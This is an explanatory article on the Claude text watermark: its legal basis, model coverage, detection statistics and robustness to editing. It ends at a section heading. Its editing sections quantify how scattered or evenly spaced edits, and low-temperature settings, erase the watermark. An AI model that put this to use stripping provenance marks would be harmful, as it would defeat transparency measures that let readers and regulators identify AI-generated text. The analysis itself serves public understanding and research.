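# The Claude text watermark: whether it survives editing, who can check for it, and whether it identifies users

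## What did Anthropic announce, and which Claude text is watermarked?

The American company Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI language models. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that text from new Claude models would carry a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Readers can't see the pattern, but software with the right secret number can look for it. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but applies it to Claude's text worldwide. The text contains no hidden characters or label. The pattern is in the wording, so it remains when someone copies a paragraph into an email or a school essay.

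### How a secret key can settle the choice of a word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the process with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Software converts the five words into five numbers, one for each token. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for every possible next token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

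After "The capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability falls on one word, so chance plays little part in what comes next. In other places, several words would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "sugary" is very unlikely but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible. Without a watermark, the choice between them depends on an arbitrary random number.

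The watermark changes where that random number comes from. The software combines a secret number, the key, with the preceding few words and uses the result to choose the next word. Anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation on a finished text and check whether its words agree with the key more often than they would by chance. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are effectively random to the players, but someone who recorded them and knows pi could recognise the sequence afterwards.

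The key does not consistently favor one word over another. It may select "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next because the preceding words differ. It selects only among words the model could well have used anyway, so it should not introduce an obscure synonym for "cloudy" such as "nubilous", Anthropic's own example. The key has no effect where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the pattern than ordinary prose. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

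Anthropic reports that its internal tests found the watermark had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing, but it gives no figures. More detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which gave some Gemini users a watermarked version of the model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary version. The difference was not statistically significant, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Those tests did not cover Claude, so the only evidence for Claude is Anthropic's own report.

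### From the EU code to the first watermarked model

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems new to the market. Providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

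Alongside the law, there is a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among them. One practical advantage of signing is that, according to the Commission, enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. PPC Land, a marketing trade news site, reports that the Code requires providers to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Anthropic's own commitment has no minimum length and covers all text that a supported model generates, though the company warns that very short passages may contain too little of the pattern to detect.

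Anthropic says it signed in July. It explained the consequences in a help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which PPC Land dates to 10 August. On 11 August, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that the marks would apply worldwide and could survive some editing. On 12 August, Axios warned press offices in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that a release drafted by a person might carry an AI signature if Claude had merely tidied or translated it. On 14 August, Anthropic published the longer post quoted above, naming the method and answering questions it had received.

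At that point no Claude model had launched under the new rule. The latest, Claude Opus 5, had come out on 24 July, nine days before the duty took effect, so it fell into the transition period. The first launches after the deadline were Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for that day confirm that text from both carries the watermark and that developers don't need to change their software. TechSpot describes them as the first new Claude models with the feature. MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic was also beginning to offer a detector, though only in a private preview.

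Anthropic added the older models later, including Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November. By 10 November it also listed Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as covered. Its table on 13 November still had gaps for four models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations. By 3 December Anthropic had filled those gaps and added Opus 3, a much older model, so the last extension came in the weeks around the legal deadline of 2 December.

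### Which models, products and countries

In the 3 December version of its help page, Anthropic lists nineteen models with text watermarks. The table below combines that list with the launch dates and earlier versions of the page.

| Claude models | Watermark in text | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | From launch, 1 September 2026 | None listed |
| Opus 5.5 | From launch, 22 September | None listed |
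| Sonnet 5.5 | From launch, 28 September | None listed |
| Haiku 5.5 | From launch, 7 October | None listed |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | From launch, 9 November | None listed |
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 | Announced 3 November | Amazon Bedrock followed by about 10 November |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Announced 3 November | Amazon Bedrock as above; changed sampling settings |
| Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Covered by 10 November | None listed |
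| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Incomplete on 13 November, complete by 3 December | Changed sampling settings |
| Opus 3 | Covered by 3 December | Changed sampling settings; Anthropic's own products only |

Anthropic applies the text watermark at the level of the model, so Claude's text carries it whichever product is used. The products include the Claude app, Claude Code (for programmers), Claude Cowork (for general office work), Claude Tag (which works in Slack channels) and the API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude. Text from Claude is also watermarked when customers use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, except for text from Opus 3. A person may therefore receive watermarked text from a company's chatbot or writing tool without knowing that it uses Claude.

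The watermark applies worldwide at launch, although the AI Act governs only the European market. Anthropic says it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". It will keep evaluating other approaches, so the worldwide coverage may not be permanent.

The exception for changed sampling settings needs some explaining. Three settings, which developers can adjust through the API on some models, govern the random draw described earlier:

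- temperature makes the probabilities more even or less even, so that at a very low temperature the likeliest token wins almost every time;
- top_k limits the draw to a fixed number of the likeliest tokens;
- top_p limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

For six older models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3), Anthropic warns that the text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes any of the three settings from its default. Anthropic gives no reason, but a likely one is that these settings can remove the random choice between tokens on which the watermark depends. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the key cannot affect which token is chosen.

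Newer models mostly avoid the problem by not allowing the change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return an error when a developer sets any of the three settings to a non-default value, and Anthropic warns developers moving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 that they can get the same error. But a business that runs an older model such as Haiku 4.5 at a low temperature to get repeatable answers may be producing text with a weak watermark or none.

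A larger gap is everything Claude wrote before coverage began. The watermark is created as the model generates text, so Anthropic cannot add it to text that already exists. A report drafted with Opus 4.7 in August 2026 has no watermark, while one drafted with the same model in December should have one. Anthropic's table does not include Claude Opus 4.1, which the company withdrew from the API on 5 August. As PPC Land points out, the law does not require providers to go back and mark what their systems generated before 2 August. Anyone who checks a text and finds no watermark would need to know which model wrote it, and when, before drawing much from the result.

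### The watermark and the label on files

Anthropic announced a second kind of mark at the same time, and news reports often described the two together. When Claude produces a supported type of file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches a Content Credential, a short, cryptographically signed note that records that Claude made or processed the file. The note is stored in the file's metadata (information kept alongside the contents) and follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use.

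A Content Credential is stored alongside a picture and leaves the picture itself unchanged, so taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or sometimes just re-saving it can remove the credential. The text watermark is in the wording itself, so it weakens only as the wording changes.

Checking a file also differs from checking text. Any program that supports C2PA can read a Content Credential, and Anthropic offers a free page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which runs in the user's browser and does not upload the file. The page reads only the attached credential, not the text, so submitting a file with an essay pasted into it will not show whether Claude wrote the essay.

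Coverage is also narrower for files, because Anthropic can attach a credential only where a platform offers Claude's file-making features. Those platforms are the Claude apps and the API, including the versions on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Ordinary chat text is not a file, so it gets only the watermark. PPC Land saw this as a possible weakness because it reads the Code as saying that providers should use at least two layers of marking.

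### Three questions from users

In its August post, Anthropic answers many questions about the watermark and says it changes neither the price nor the legal ownership of the text. The three questions that most directly affect people who use Claude or receive its writing are whether the watermark survives editing, who can check for it, and whether it identifies users. The answers are Anthropic's own statements, and the post includes no measurements on editing.

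- Does the watermark survive editing? Anthropic expects that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", while a rewrite that replaces every word will.
- Who can check a text for it? For now, only organisations that Anthropic approves, such as regulators, news media, researchers and some business customers, with wider access planned but no date given.
- Does it identify the user? No, according to Anthropic: neither the watermark nor the key contains anything from which someone could recover the user, their organisation or their chats.

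## How does a detector recognise the watermark?

A detector counts how often the tokens of a text agree with the key. Unmarked text agrees about half the time. Watermarked text agrees somewhat more often, and over a few hundred words the excess can become too large to attribute to chance.

Anthropic adapted Claude's watermark from SynthID-Text, a public method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, describes the steps, and Google DeepMind has released code for it. The measured detection rates come from other companies' models, which anyone can download and test.

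### From the key to zeros and ones

The first step uses a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number. The same input always gives the same number, and a slightly different input gives an unrelated one.

Before each new token, the software hashes the key together with the last few tokens of the text. This stretch of text is the context window, and in the Nature paper it is four tokens long. In "The weather today was cold and…", counting each word as one token, the context window is "today was cold and". The software then hashes the result again with each word that might come next, and reduces the answer to a 0 or a 1:

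- seed = hash(key, last four tokens)
- 0 or 1 = hash(seed, possible next token, layer number)

The layer number is needed because the software gives each token a new 0 or 1 in each of several layers. About half the vocabulary gets a 1 in each layer. Without the key, the zeros and ones look random. In Google DeepMind's released code, *SynthID Text*, the key is a list of whole numbers, one for each layer.

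A token with a 1 is a match. The software's task is to make matches slightly more common than they would otherwise be.

### A tournament between "overcast" and "grey"

It does this with a knockout tournament. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each. The software draws several candidates according to those probabilities, so the same word can come up more than once, and sorts them into random pairs. In each pair, a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0. If both have the same number, the software picks one at random. The winners go through to the next layer, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

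A tournament with two layers needs four candidates. Say the key and the words "today was cold and" give these numbers:

| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 |

The software draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "overcast". In layer 1, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0 in the first pair. The second pair contains "overcast" twice, so "overcast" goes through. In layer 2, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0. The sentence now reads "The weather today was cold and overcast". A detector that later checks "overcast" will find a 0 for layer 1 and a 1 for layer 2, which is one match out of two.

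A different draw could have produced "grey", which comes up about 56% of the time with these numbers, compared with about 44% for "overcast". The key therefore changes the odds but doesn't determine the word.

The numbers change with the context, so over many contexts the shifts cancel out. With a single layer, "overcast" wins 75% of the time when it alone has a 1, 25% when only "grey" has one, and 50% when they tie. The average is 50%, the same probability the model assigned. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of probabilities as long as each contest has two competitors, and they call this version non-distortionary. Using three or more competitors makes the watermark stronger, but it changes how often words appear and somewhat reduces quality. Google uses the two-competitor version in Gemini.

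The Nature paper's experiments mostly use 30 layers. Running that tournament in full would take more than a billion candidates for every token, so software can use a shortcut. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. In each layer, the software multiplies a token's probability by (1 + g − q), where g is the token's own 0 or 1 and q is the total probability of all the tokens with a 1. If "overcast" has a probability of 50% and is the only token with a 1, its new probability is 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%, the same result as before. On Google's Gemma 7B model, 30 layers raised the time per token only slightly, from 15.53 to 15.62 thousandths of a second.

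### Contexts that come up twice

The hash produces the same zeros and ones whenever the same four tokens recur. In a report that keeps using the phrase "on the basis of", the software would favour the same next words every time. Earlier research had found that a repeated bias of this kind can trap a model in loops.

SynthID-Text handles this with repeated-context masking. The software keeps a list of the contexts it has already used, and when one recurs, it skips the tournament and draws the next token in the ordinary way, leaving it unmarked. In the paper's main setting, the software clears the list after each response. Keeping the list for longer preserves more variety between responses, but it can make the watermark harder to detect and takes more computing. The detector that Feng and colleagues built also skips repeated contexts, since the tokens after them contain no evidence either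 way.

It is less obvious whether contexts in the user's prompt count as already used. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, notes that the reference code starts with an empty list and ignores the prompt. Desyatirikov also built a variant that puts the prompt's contexts on the list first. When the model copied a phrase from the prompt, this variant treated the phrase as already used and left the next word unmarked. Anthropic has not said whether Claude's software works this way. If it does, an answer that quotes heavily from a user's document would carry less of the watermark than its length suggests.

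### How often a watermarked token matches

How much the key can affect the choice of token depends on the model's probabilities at that point. With a single layer, the software draws two candidates, and the chance that both are the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σp². If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, that chance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

If the two candidates are the same, there is nothing to choose between, and the token has a 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a 0 only when both of them do, which happens a quarter of the time, so it has a 1 three-quarters of the time. Putting the two cases together:

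match rate = 1/2 × Σp² + 3/4 × (1 − Σp²) = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, state the result in the same form. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, write it as (3 − Σp²)/4, which is the same number. Some examples:

| Probabilities of the possible next tokens | Σp² | Match rate in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token, certain | 1.00 | 50% |
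| 99% and 1% | 0.98 | 50.5% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 54.5% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.58 | 60.5% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| Four tokens at 25% each | 0.25 | 68.8% |

The match rate for one layer never exceeds 75%, however many words would fit. Popular illustrations can suggest a higher rate. *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, an explainer from the technology publisher Every, shows a paragraph in which seven of eight interchangeable words match the key, compared with four of eight in an ordinary paragraph. Every labels these figures as illustrative, and the real gap is narrower.

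The first row of the table applies to exact facts. After "2 + 2 =", both candidates will be "4", and the chance that "4" has a 1 is 50%, the same as for any word a person might type, so the answer adds no evidence. The same is true of much computer code, although Anthropic notes that comments in code allow more choice of wording and can still carry some of the pattern.

This freedom is called entropy, and it depends on the model as well as the subject. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. Claude's text could therefore carry a weaker watermark per word than text from the small models that researchers usually test. The published method also needs the sampling temperature to be above zero and top_k to be at least two.

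Each extra layer provides more evidence, because it gives the token another chance to match, but it adds less than the layer before. Once the first layer has shifted the odds towards one word, less choice remains for the second. For two equally likely words, the expected match rate is 62.5% in the first layer and 60.9% in the second, and it keeps falling in later layers. Omidi and colleagues show that if a detector weighs all layers equally, adding layers eventually makes it worse, because the late ones contribute almost nothing but noise. The Nature paper also describes a Bayesian score, which uses examples of marked and unmarked text to estimate how much each result should count. According to Omidi and colleagues, extra layers don't harm that score, although the benefit levels off.

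### From matches to a score

To check a passage, a detector needs the text, the key and the same method of splitting text into tokens. It doesn't need Claude, the prompt or a record of the conversation. For each token from the fifth onwards, it hashes the key with the previous four tokens, works out whether the token has a 1, and adds the result to the count. It skips the first four tokens because each has fewer than four tokens before it in the passage. The passage can start anywhere in an answer.

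A toy detector shows how the count turns into a verdict. It has one layer, and watermarked text matches 60% of the time on average, roughly what the formula gives for a series of 70–30 choices. Those values make the arithmetic easy and are not Anthropic's.

In an unmarked text of T tokens, the expected number of matches is T/2, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far chance moves a count from its average, is √T/2. The detection score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds T/2:

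z = (matches − T/2) / (√T/2)

Watermarked text has 0.6T matches on average, which is 0.1T more than chance. Dividing 0.1T by √T/2 gives an average score of z = 0.2√T, or 2.8 at 200 tokens and 4.0 at 400.

The detector also needs a threshold. About 1% of unmarked texts score 2.33 or more by luck, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The true-positive rate then depends on the length:

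| Tokens | Matches expected by chance | Matches needed | Average matches in watermarked text | Average score | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 34 | 30 | 1.4 | About 15% |
| 100 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 2.0 | About 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 117 | 120 | 2.8 | About 70% |
| 400 | 200 | 224 | 240 | 4.0 | About 95% |
| 800 | 400 | 433 | 480 | 5.7 | Over 99% |

The toy detector misses most watermarked texts of 50 tokens, about the length of a short email. At 200 tokens, the average watermarked text has only three more matches than the threshold, so nearly a third fall below it. The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text has to be four times as long to double its score.

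The match rate matters more than the length. If it falls from 60% to 55%, the excess over chance halves, and the text must be four times as long to reach the same score. At 52%, which is plausible for text with few free choices, the average score does not reach the threshold until about 3,400 tokens (about 2,500 English words).

Stricter thresholds also require longer texts. For a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the score must reach 3.09, which the average watermarked text in the toy example does at about 240 tokens. For a rate of one in a million, the score must reach 4.75, which takes about 565 tokens.

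The formula treats each token as independent evidence, like a separate coin toss. Delbianco and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one layer and an average match rate of 59.5%, almost the same as the toy example's. Their tokens behaved independently as long as contexts did not repeat. They warn against assuming the same of a tournament with many layers, where the results for a single token affect one another. Their simulated text also lacked the structure of real language.

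### What tests on open models found

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured detection on text from real models. They applied the non-distortionary version of the open-source SynthID-Text to Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions and wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, both with and without the watermark.

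The detector averaged the zeros and ones across all tokens and layers. For each text length, Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the unwatermarked texts. They also reported the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
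|---|---|---|
| Prose, true-positive rate at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose, true-positive rate at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Prose, AUROC at full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Code, AUROC at full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detector caught only about four in ten of these unedited texts at 200 tokens and fewer than six in ten at 400. Both results are well below the toy detector's 70% and 95%, and the improvement with length is smaller than the toy would predict. One likely reason is that the toy gives every text the same match rate. In a real collection, some answers give the model plenty of choice and others hardly any, and doubling the length of an answer with little choice doesn't help detection much.

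The type of detector probably matters as well. According to Omidi and colleagues, Google's own test reached a true-positive rate of 85% at 400 tokens, also with 1% false positives. That test used the Bayesian score, an older Gemma model and questions that call for explanations several sentences long. Its unmarked texts were written by people, whereas Nemecek and colleagues used unmarked text from the same model. The gap between 85% and 59% therefore can't be attributed to the scoring method alone, but the simplest detector available, an average that weights every layer equally, is not the best one.

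For code, detection was close to chance at every length tested. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those pairs apart. The samples were also short. On Gemma, fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues had too few long programs to show whether detection would improve over several pages of code.

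They also checked whether the watermark made code worse, the main complaint after Anthropic's announcement. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of those without it. On Llama, the pass rate was 3.1 percentage points lower with the watermark, a small drop but more than chance would explain.

The experiment covers two fairly small models, English prompts and default settings, so 39% is not an estimate for Claude. Detection may work less well on Claude's text if its word choices are more predictable, or better if Anthropic uses a trained score or a stronger setting. Long prose should still be easiest to detect, and short texts and code hardest, because that pattern follows from the method.

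Delbianco and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice's 200-token rule covers when a provider must apply the mark, and that a text just over the limit may still be too short for a firm conclusion.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Researchers use the name SynthID-Text for many combinations of settings, so "a version of SynthID-Text" could describe watermarks of very different strengths. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses 31 layers and a window of four tokens. Feng and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with 30 layers and a window of one preceding token, and Desyatirikov's reference model had nine keys. Anthropic has published almost none of these settings for Claude.

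| Setting | In the 2024 Nature paper | What Anthropic has said about Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Four tokens | "A few words that come before" |
| Number of keys, or layers | Usually 30 | Nothing |
| Strength (competitors per contest) | Two, or more for a stronger mark | No number; says only the source of randomness changes |
| Memory for repeated contexts | Usually one response | Nothing |
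| Scoring method | Several, including a Bayesian score | Nothing |
| Threshold | Set for 1% false positives in the main tests | Nothing |
| Minimum length | None; detection improves with length | Very short passages may give no reliable signal |

Of these missing details, the strength is the easiest to guess, because Anthropic's statement that only the source of the randomness changes fits the two-competitor version. The context window is harder to guess, and it affects how well the watermark survives editing, because changing one word also changes the hash for the next few. Without the threshold and the scoring method, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the detector misses Claude's text or flags someone else's.

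Nemecek and colleagues also raise the possibility that Anthropic switches the watermark off wherever the model has too little choice. Anthropic says the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required. This could mean that there is a deliberate cutoff, or only that a tournament between two identical candidates changes nothing. In code and other constrained text, a cutoff would remove even the faint evidence that nearly certain words provide, and a reader couldn't detect the cutoff from the text itself. In the 3 December version of its help page, Anthropic promises more detailed technical guidance but gives no date.

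## How much editing does the watermark survive?

Copying and pasting leaves the watermark intact, but editing weakens it. Anthropic expects some of it to survive light editing and none to survive a rewrite that replaces every word. According to its help page, Claude's text may have no detectable mark after heavy editing or after someone mixes it into other writing.

Researchers can use the public method to calculate how quickly editing should weaken the watermark, and they have tested edited text from open models. Nobody has published a test of Anthropic's own detector on edited Claude text.

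### One changed word affects five tokens

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* states that a token keeps its signal only if both the token and its context window are unchanged, because a detector checks the two together.

With a context window of four tokens, as in the public reference code, changing one token also affects how the detector scores the next four. In the sentence "The weather today was cold and overcast with some rain", again counting each word as one token, suppose an editor changes "cold" to "chilly". The detector then gets the wrong context for "and", "overcast", "with" and "some", so the edit affects five tokens in total. The word "rain" is unaffected because the four tokens before it are still "and overcast with some".

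Those five tokens now match the key about half the time, as any unmarked text does, so they aren't evidence against the watermark. The rest of the passage still matches more often than chance, which is why the watermark fades gradually.

Deleting a word removes a marked token, and inserting one adds an unmarked token. Either edit also gives the next four tokens the wrong context. Even a change that a reader would overlook can matter. If a word processor turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, those tokens change unless the detector converts them back first.

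### Edits scattered through a text

Suppose an editor replaces a random share p of the tokens. A token keeps its signal only if it and the four tokens before it all escape, so the share of the signal that remains is, on average:

signal left = (1 − p)^5

All layers of the tournament use the same context, so the number of layers doesn't change this share. The table shows the formula's results for the toy detector from the previous section, with a 400-token text and a 1% false-positive rate.

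| Tokens replaced | Signal left | Average score | True-positive rate | Tokens needed to average 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.0 | About 95% | 400 |
| 5% | 77% | 3.1 | About 78% | 670 |
| 10% | 59% | 2.4 | About 51% | 1,150 |
| 20% | 33% | 1.3 | About 15% | 3,700 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.7 | About 5% | 14,200 |

Most people would call changing one word in ten light editing. In the toy example, this leaves more than half of the signal, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't remove the watermark "completely". But in about half of these texts, the remaining signal would be too weak for the detector to find.

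A stricter threshold makes this worse. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another watermark, argues that legal and regulatory uses need a guaranteed limit on false accusations, such as one in 10,000 documents. It rejects SynthID-Text's Bayesian score because that score offers no principled way to set such a limit. The toy detector would need a threshold of 3.72 to meet this limit. It would then flag about 61% of unedited 400-token texts, and about 9% of those with a tenth of their tokens replaced by an editor.

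### Where the edits fall

The position of the edits matters as much as their number. If a writer replaces 40 consecutive tokens in a 400-token text, the change affects those 40 tokens and the four that follow, and the average score falls only from 4.0 to about 3.6. If the writer instead changes 40 single tokens, each at least five tokens from the next, the changes affect 200 tokens and the average score falls to 2.0. Placing the 40 edits at random affects about 164 tokens, because some edits land close together and affect some of the same tokens.

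Evenly spaced edits weaken the watermark most. If an editor changes every fifth token, each remaining token has a changed one among the four before it, so no signal is left even though 80% of the tokens are original. With a window of this size, removing the watermark therefore takes much less than Anthropic's "complete rewrite". Raschka also puts the threshold lower than Anthropic does, at moderate to severe editing and rephrasing.

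Moving text around weakens the watermark less. Swapping two paragraphs changes the context only for the first four tokens after each new join. Shuffling the sentences in a text removes about a fifth of the signal if each sentence is 20 tokens long.

Real editors don't pick words at random, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. People tend to rework one sentence and leave the next alone, which preserves more of the watermark than scattered changes do. But they also tend to replace words that have good alternatives, such as "overcast", and those words carry most of the evidence. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) mentions an attack that deliberately rewrites the words most likely to carry the signal.

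### Claude's context window is unknown

All of these numbers depend on the four-token window, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of Claude's. With a window of h tokens, the share of the signal left is (1 − p)^(h + 1), so a longer window makes the watermark more fragile:

| Context window | Tokens affected by one change | Signal left, 5% replaced | Signal left, 10% replaced | Signal left, 20% replaced |
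|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 4 tokens | 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 14 tokens | 15 | 46% | 21% | 4% |

The last row comes from the only outside estimate, which is loose. Desyatirikov had Claude Fable 5.1 write long numbers and then choose a word, and checked whether the choice shifted with the digits. The results suggest a window of at most fourteen tokens. This assumes that the watermark caused the shifts and that Desyatirikov correctly inferred how Claude splits numbers into tokens. The experiment could not establish a lower limit. Anthropic's phrase "a few words" suggests a window much shorter than fourteen tokens.

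Tests of other watermarks also suggest that a short window helps. *WeaveMark* (2026) describes a watermark that carries a hidden message and uses a two-token window. The watermark beat every rival tested when synonyms replaced 10% or 20% of the words. At 30%, it recovered 20% of the 12-bit messages from 200-token texts, while RSBH, a rival with a one-token window, recovered 26%. The shorter window only partly explains this, because RSBH also biases the model's word choices more strongly, which somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

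The drawback of a short window is that the same contexts come up more often, which gives outsiders more chances to work out which words the key favours.

Editing makes even a watermark with no context window harder to detect. *MarkTune* (2025) tests two watermarks that developers build into a model's weights, so detection doesn't depend on the preceding tokens. For one of them, GaussMark, the true-positive rate was 80% after random deletion of 2% of the words and 5% after deletion of half, which would also leave the text barely usable. The rates were higher for random insertion, at 84% and 13% for the same two levels.

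### What happened when researchers edited SynthID-Text

Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, measured how well SynthID-Text withstands random edits. Their paper proposes a different watermark and uses SynthID-Text for comparison. Three small open models each continued 500 passages of web text, writing 200 tokens at a time. The researchers then damaged the results in two separate ways. In one test, they deleted each word with a probability of 15%. In the other, they inserted random tokens from the vocabulary, equal to 15% of the text's length. They compared the scores with those of 1,000 texts written by people, using the AUROC:

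| Model | Unedited | After word deletion | After token insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9995 | 0.9998 | 0.9987 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 1.0000 | 0.9992 | 0.9999 |

The watermark seems barely affected, although with a four-token window, either edit should cut the average score roughly in half. Both can be true if the scores started so high that half was still far above any score in the human texts. The AUROC is a poor measure of the loss here because it starts so close to its maximum. For Pythia, it was slightly higher after the deletions than before them. In the same test, the AUROC for another watermark, ITS, fell to between 0.59 and 0.78.

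Wang and Li warn that a high AUROC after editing does not guarantee a high true-positive rate at a threshold set on clean text, and they publish no such rates for the edited texts. Their lowest AUROC, 0.9987, still limits how low that rate could be. It means that a human text scores higher than an edited watermarked one in about 0.13% of pairs. At a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, every watermarked text that is missed scores lower than at least 1% of the human texts, so at most 13% of the watermarked texts can be missed, and the true-positive rate must be at least 87%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the same calculation gives no lower bound.

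The gap can be much wider when the signal is weaker. The toy detector has an AUROC of about 0.98 on texts with an average score of 3.0. It catches about 75% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 4% at a rate of one in a million.

### Why the unedited rates differ so much

Before any editing, Wang and Li's detector caught 99.8% to 100% of SynthID-Text passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the chat-model tests described earlier, Nemecek and colleagues caught only 39% of 200-token passages.

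Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of text. Wang and Li had small models continue web pages, a task with many plausible next words. They sampled at a temperature of 1 from the whole vocabulary and kept the models from stopping before 200 tokens. The larger chat models probably had fewer plausible words to choose from. The scoring methods may also have differed.

The toy detector would need a match rate of about 68% to catch 99.8% of 200-token texts, but only about 57% to catch 39% of them. Real detectors combine many layers, so these figures are only a rough guide to each signal's strength, but they show why the same edit can have such different effects. If an editor deletes 15% of the tokens from the texts with the weaker signal, the share that the toy detector catches falls from 39% to about 9%.

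Claude is a chat model, so its answers are probably closer to those in Nemecek and colleagues' test. The ByteMark results are therefore a better guide to how well a strong watermark survives random damage than to how well Claude's would survive editing.

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* describes a more realistic edit, though with a different watermark, Gumbel-max, that also uses the four preceding tokens. The researchers had the open model Qwen3.5-9B write three watermarked analyses for a report on a database failure. They then turned the watermark off and had the same model revise the wording, changing at most 3% of the tokens. About 96% of the tokens in the revised sections (2,008 of 2,095) still carried a usable signal.

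The polish barely weakened the watermark in this case. The formula predicts 86% if the model had changed the full 3% at random positions, but the model may have made fewer changes than the limit allowed, or made them close together. Either would be typical of a light polish.

### Excerpts and mixed documents

An excerpt loses the signal only in its first four tokens, but it provides less evidence because it is shorter. In the toy example, a 100-token excerpt from a 400-token answer averages 2.0, compared with 4.0 for the full answer.

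Surrounding the answer with other writing can have the same effect. Suppose someone pastes 400 marked tokens, unchanged, into a report that then totals 1,600 tokens. About 800 matches would occur by chance, and the detector finds about 840. The standard deviation is 20, so the average score is again 2.0. The other 1,200 tokens add no evidence of the watermark, but their chance variation makes the extra 40 matches harder to detect.

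Nemecek and colleagues review earlier research which found that marked passages inside human writing remain detectable as long as enough marked tokens are left. The number needed depends on the amount of other text and on the threshold. If the same report contained only 200 marked tokens and an editor replaced a tenth of them at random, the average score would be about 0.6.

### Searching a document in windows

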